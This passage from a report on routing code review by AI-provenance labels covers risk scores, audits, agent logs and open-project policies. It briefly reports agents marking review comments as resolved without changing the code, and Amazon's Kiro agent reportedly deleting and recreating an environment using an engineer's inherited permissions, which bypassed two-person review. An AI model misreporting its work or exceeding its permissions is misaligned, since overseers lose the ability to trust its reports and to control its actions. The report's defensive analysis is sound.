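Some tools already route pull requests by estimated risk. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the coding tool's Approval Agents either approve a pull request or assign reviewers to it. They decide based on the team's instructions and policy files, the findings of AI reviewers and a risk threshold. A team could add provenance as another input to such a system.

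In the example, a label should have very little weight. The defect rate is 6.0% for labelled changes and 5.0% for unlabelled ones, so a label multiplies the odds of a defect by about 1.2. If the other evidence put an unlabelled change's risk of a defect at 10%, a label would raise the estimate to about 12%. The label would affect how a change is treated only if the change was already close to the threshold, so missing and false labels would do little harm. The label should have even less weight if AI-made changes are riskier mainly because they are larger, since the score already includes size.

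This protection works only if the label adjusts the score. The Wharton commentary recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, legal compliance or customers. If a company applied that literally, a change to the checkout system would get senior review only if it had an AI label, so someone could avoid the review by deleting the label. Requiring senior review for every change to the checkout system would close this gap.

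Contributors can also learn to exploit a score. If it is the careful contributors who label their work, a model trained on past changes will rate labelled changes as safer, and careless contributors can then add a label to get a lighter review. A model trained on the project's own review records would also reproduce the distortion described above, in which close review made labelled work look three times as risky.

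### Random audits of unlabelled work

The project can correct those figures with an audit, reviewing a random sample of unlabelled changes as closely as the labelled ones. Software should make the selection after each change arrives, so that contributors cannot predict or avoid it.

Suppose the example project routes by label but sets aside 30 of its 180 close reviews for audits. If labelled work is as risky as other AI-made work, the expected catch falls only from 21.0 defects to 20.9. If careful people label and careless people don't, it rises from 17.4 to 18.0. Audits would lower the catch more if the project used a good risk score, because each audit would replace a review of a change that looked dangerous. The catch would then fall from 26.0 to about 24.8, or by less if the audits replaced reviews of the 30 lowest-scoring changes among the 180.

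The main benefit of the audits is information, which accumulates slowly. One batch of 30 audits would find one or two defects, too few to support any conclusion. After ten batches, the project in which careful people label their work would have found about 14 defects in 300 audited changes (4.7%) and 24 in 1,500 labelled ones (1.6%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the project would have good reason to stop favouring labelled work for close review.

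These audits measure defects and do not detect missing labels. A company could check whether AI made an unlabelled change by comparing the change with the logs of its coding tools. An open project can only ask the author, and detectors of AI-generated code are too unreliable to verify the answer. Audits in an open project therefore do little to deter people from leaving labels off, but they still show the harm the omissions cause.

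### Companies and open projects

A company can decide which AI tools its staff use, give each agent its own account and keep the logs. *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends separate identities so that logs distinguish agents' actions from people's. Brandwine told The Register that every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and that the logs show "this agent did this on behalf of Eric". Eric remains responsible for the result. Deleting a trailer in such a company hides very little, because the tool's log still has the session.

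Labels can be close to complete under these conditions, though staff may still paste in code from a personal chatbot. But a company with tools like these is also likely to have AI write most of its code, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, so a rule to review labelled work more closely would cover nearly everything. Routing by label therefore tends to be least useful where labels are most reliable. To choose which changes to review closely, such a company can use the rest of the record, including which agent made the change, what it had permission to do and how its earlier changes turned out.

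An open project has almost none of this. Its maintainers cannot see a stranger's computer, and many contributors have no history to consult. Rahman and colleagues cite research finding that casual contributors were about 49% of contributors to popular GitHub projects but made only 1.7% of the commits. They also cite a study that found more disclosure of AI use in projects with an explicit AI policy. That is encouraging for projects that ask, but it cannot show how many contributors still use AI and do not disclose it.

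Some open projects set conditions that everyone must meet, which removes the need to know who used AI. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, does this. AutoGPT's automatic checks block a pull request unless tests cover enough of the code. An agent whose pull request is blocked goes back and writes the tests without anyone asking. Some agents mark reviewers' comments as resolved without changing the code, so the project requires them to cite the commit that resolved each one.

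AutoGPT also uses its contributor licence agreement as "a human detector". To sign it, contributors have to log in to a separate site in a browser, which agents currently do badly. The project closes any pull request whose author has not signed after a week. A signature shows that a person took part, but not that the person read the code, and the check will stop working once people trust agents with their browser logins.

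European law may require AI agents to label their conversation in open projects, though it doesn't require labels on code. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's final guidelines, agents must be designed to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to deal directly with people. They must also identify the person they act for. These rules would seem to cover an agent that answers a maintainer's questions in a review, so the maintainer could learn that an AI was replying even if nothing in the commit showed who wrote the code.

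### Harm that leaves nothing to label

A provenance label has to be attached to something, such as a commit or an article. Agents also delete files, change settings and give advice, and these actions can cause damage without producing any work to review.

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to one of its systems. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon disputed this explanation in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, blaming "misconfigured access controls" and saying the problem affected one service in one of 39 regions. On either account, no AI-made file was waiting for a reviewer. SC Media argues that Kiro had inherited an engineer's permissions and so avoided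 the two-person review required for changes made by a person.

A log of actions covers such cases because it records what the agent did, whether or not the action left any work behind. Here is an invented example:

```
10:42  agent-17 for h.lund   read wiki page "Checkout settings"
10:43  agent-17 for h.lund   advised "set the timeout to zero"
10:51  h.lund                changed checkout timeout to zero
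11:20  agent-17 for h.lund   deleted test environment 3
```

Lund typed the change at 10:51 herself, so she could honestly leave it unlabelled. Someone investigating an outage could still see that she had followed an agent's advice, and which wiki page the advice came from. The deletion at 11:20 would never appear in the project's history, because it changed no code. If the agent had used Lund's login, all four lines would show only her name, and investigators could not tell her decisions from the agent's.

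A log only helps after the event, so some tools also check an action before it happens. In October, GitHub (2026) made this kind of check generally available in several Copilot products. Before Copilot runs a command, opens a file location or visits a web address, a language model assesses the request. Clearly safe requests go ahead, and the user has to approve the others. This is also a form of routing, but it depends on what the agent is about to do, and the agent's involvement is already known. The model can let a harmful command through without the user's approval, or send the user so many harmless ones that approving them becomes the repetitive task Brandwine warned about.

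Logs also have gaps. A company's logs won't include advice from a chatbot the company doesn't control, or anything an agent does on an outside contributor's laptop. In an open-source project, a label may be the only evidence of AI use that reaches the maintainers.

### The case for routing by label

Labels are easy to use because a project can find them with a simple search, without training a model or collecting years of defect data. A small team may have no risk score to use instead. In the example, routing by label slightly beat random choice when labelled work was typical of AI-made work. An account that the hosting site controls can also support a firm rule, such as GitHub's requirement for a second person, because nobody has to estimate anyone's honesty.

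Labels are also useful long after the review. Suppose a model that made 100 of the project's changes turns out to write faulty login code. If 30 of those changes have labels naming the model, the team can recheck them immediately. The labels don't identify the other 70, but the faults in the first 30 show the team what to look for elsewhere. Incomplete labels are therefore enough to start a recall, but a team that assumed they were complete would stop too early.

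Auditors may need to know how much of the work the AI did. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, has rules for AI agents that distinguish Assisted-by from Generated-by in commit messages. According to its notes, this lets later reviewers see which contributions AI led, which is harder to work out afterwards. The foundation also requires a named person to approve the work, and warns that a project has "the wording but not the substance" if it merges agents' output unread.

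Without labels, finding out whether AI-made work is riskier would be even harder. Most of the comparisons between agents' code and human code used trailers and account names to tell the two apart. A project that stopped recording them could not check whether its own agents were getting better or worse.

### The case against it

Contributors usually control the label, and providing it subjects their work to more review. Most methods of choosing work for review make errors, but this one also gives contributors a reason to cause them by leaving the label off. If careless contributors respond to this incentive more strongly than careful ones, the result is the case in the third row of the table, where choosing work at random would have been better.

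Routing review by label gains little even when no one conceals their use of AI. In the invented project, it caught 0.7 more defects per 1,000 changes than random selection would have, assuming that AI-made work was one and a half times as risky as human work. Several of the studies that compared the two found a smaller gap or none. The size of a change, the files it touches and its test results are available for every change, and contributors cannot remove them by editing a message.

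A label rule can also make an organisation think it has dealt with a risk. Amazon's reported rule would have looked like a direct response to its outages, but by Amazon's account, the one incident that involved AI came from a person following bad advice, and the most costly outage came from a change that skipped the approval process. Amazon reportedly introduced two-person review for its most important systems, which would have applied to both changes, labelled or not, if they affected those systems.
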